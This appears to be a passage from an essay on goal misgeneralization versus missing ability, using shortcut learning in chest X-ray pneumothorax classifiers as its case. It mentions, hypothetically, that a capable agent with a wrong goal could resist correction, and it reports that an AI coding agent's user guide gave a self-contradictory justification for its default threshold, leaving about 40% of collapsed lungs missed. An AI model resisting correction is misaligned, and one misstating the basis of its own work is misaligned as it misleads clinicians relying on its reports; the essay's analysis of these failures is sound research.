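Langosco and colleagues suggest that a wrong goal might be more dangerous than a missing ability. A capable agent can use its skill to bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes, while an incompetent one can only cause accidents. Shah and colleagues' sphere-visiting agent, for example, scored far worse with a misleading guide than it would have by moving at random or doing nothing.

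Classifiers can also do worse than chance, as Kina and Petersen's network did with its AUC of 0.23. In a clinic, the more serious problem is that the errors fall on particular groups of patients while the average looks good. Suppose 80 of 100 patients with a collapsed lung already have a drain. One network finds 76 of these 80 and 10 of the 20 untreated patients, for a sensitivity of 86%. Another finds 60 of the 80 and 15 of the 20, for a sensitivity of 75%. A hospital that compared only the overall sensitivities would choose the first network, even though it misses 10 untreated patients and the second misses 5.

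Hadshar argues that developers are unlikely to deploy a system if a very wrong goal also makes it perform badly. That protection is weak when the test patients have the same drains or come from the same hospitals as the training patients. Training several networks and referring patients to a doctor when the networks disagree, as Shah and colleagues discuss, would not always help either. Boland and colleagues trained five networks on X-rays with the noise shortcut, and all five relied on it almost completely, so they would mostly have agreed on the same wrong answers.

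The rest of the argument about capable agents doesn't apply to image classifiers. A classifier that responds to rulers can't arrange for more rulers to appear, resist correction or look for another way to reach its goal. It returns a number, and the harm depends on what doctors do with it. A lack of ability can be just as systematic, because a weak network that ignores drains may still miss many of the same untreated patients. The two failures are equally dangerous for those patients, but differ in how easily the hospital can notice and fix them.

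### Do developers need the diagnosis?

A sceptic could say that developers need to know only that a shortcut exists. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* supports this view, because it describes a repair in which nobody asked whether the original network had a wrong goal or lacked an ability. A clinician told an AI coding agent that chest drains might mislead a pneumothorax model. The agent labelled the drains automatically, balanced the training images, trained the network to discard information about drains, and added two general techniques against overconfidence.

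The repair worked well. The share of false alarms from images with drains fell from 40% to 19%, close to the 16% expected if drains had no influence. Among patients without drains, the AUC rose from 0.817 to 0.861 in one collection, from 0.873 to 0.963 in another, and from 0.701 to 0.898 at a hospital in Nagoya.

These last gains also show why the diagnosis matters, because recalibration could not have produced them. It leaves the order of patients without drains unchanged. The new network must have learned more about the lung or given more weight to what it had already learned. It's unclear which, because the agent changed several things at once and retrained the network. The agent's development process allowed for about 30 hours of computing on graphics processors. That is a modest amount, but a hospital that has bought a finished model usually can't retrain it. The hospital could still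 recalibrate the scores if the model already ranked patients well within each group.

Naming the shortcut also left the specification unsettled. In its guide for users, the agent wrote that the model has not been validated for patients with a drain, in whom it found only 55% of collapsed lungs. The agent also wrote that the default threshold favours avoiding false alarms because "a missed pneumothorax is more harmful than a false positive", but that is a reason to accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer collapsed lungs. At this threshold the model misses about 40% of collapsed lungs, and more balanced training data would not show that the threshold is in the wrong place.

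The sceptic is right when developers have balanced images, trustworthy labels and the means to retrain, since rebalancing then takes little enough effort to try without a diagnosis. Otherwise, it makes sense to start with the AUC in each group. If both AUCs are good, correcting the scores may be enough. If they are poor, refitting the last layer takes little work and is worth trying before anyone pays for new scans. Neither step checks the labels, so a radiologist would still have to look at a sample of them.
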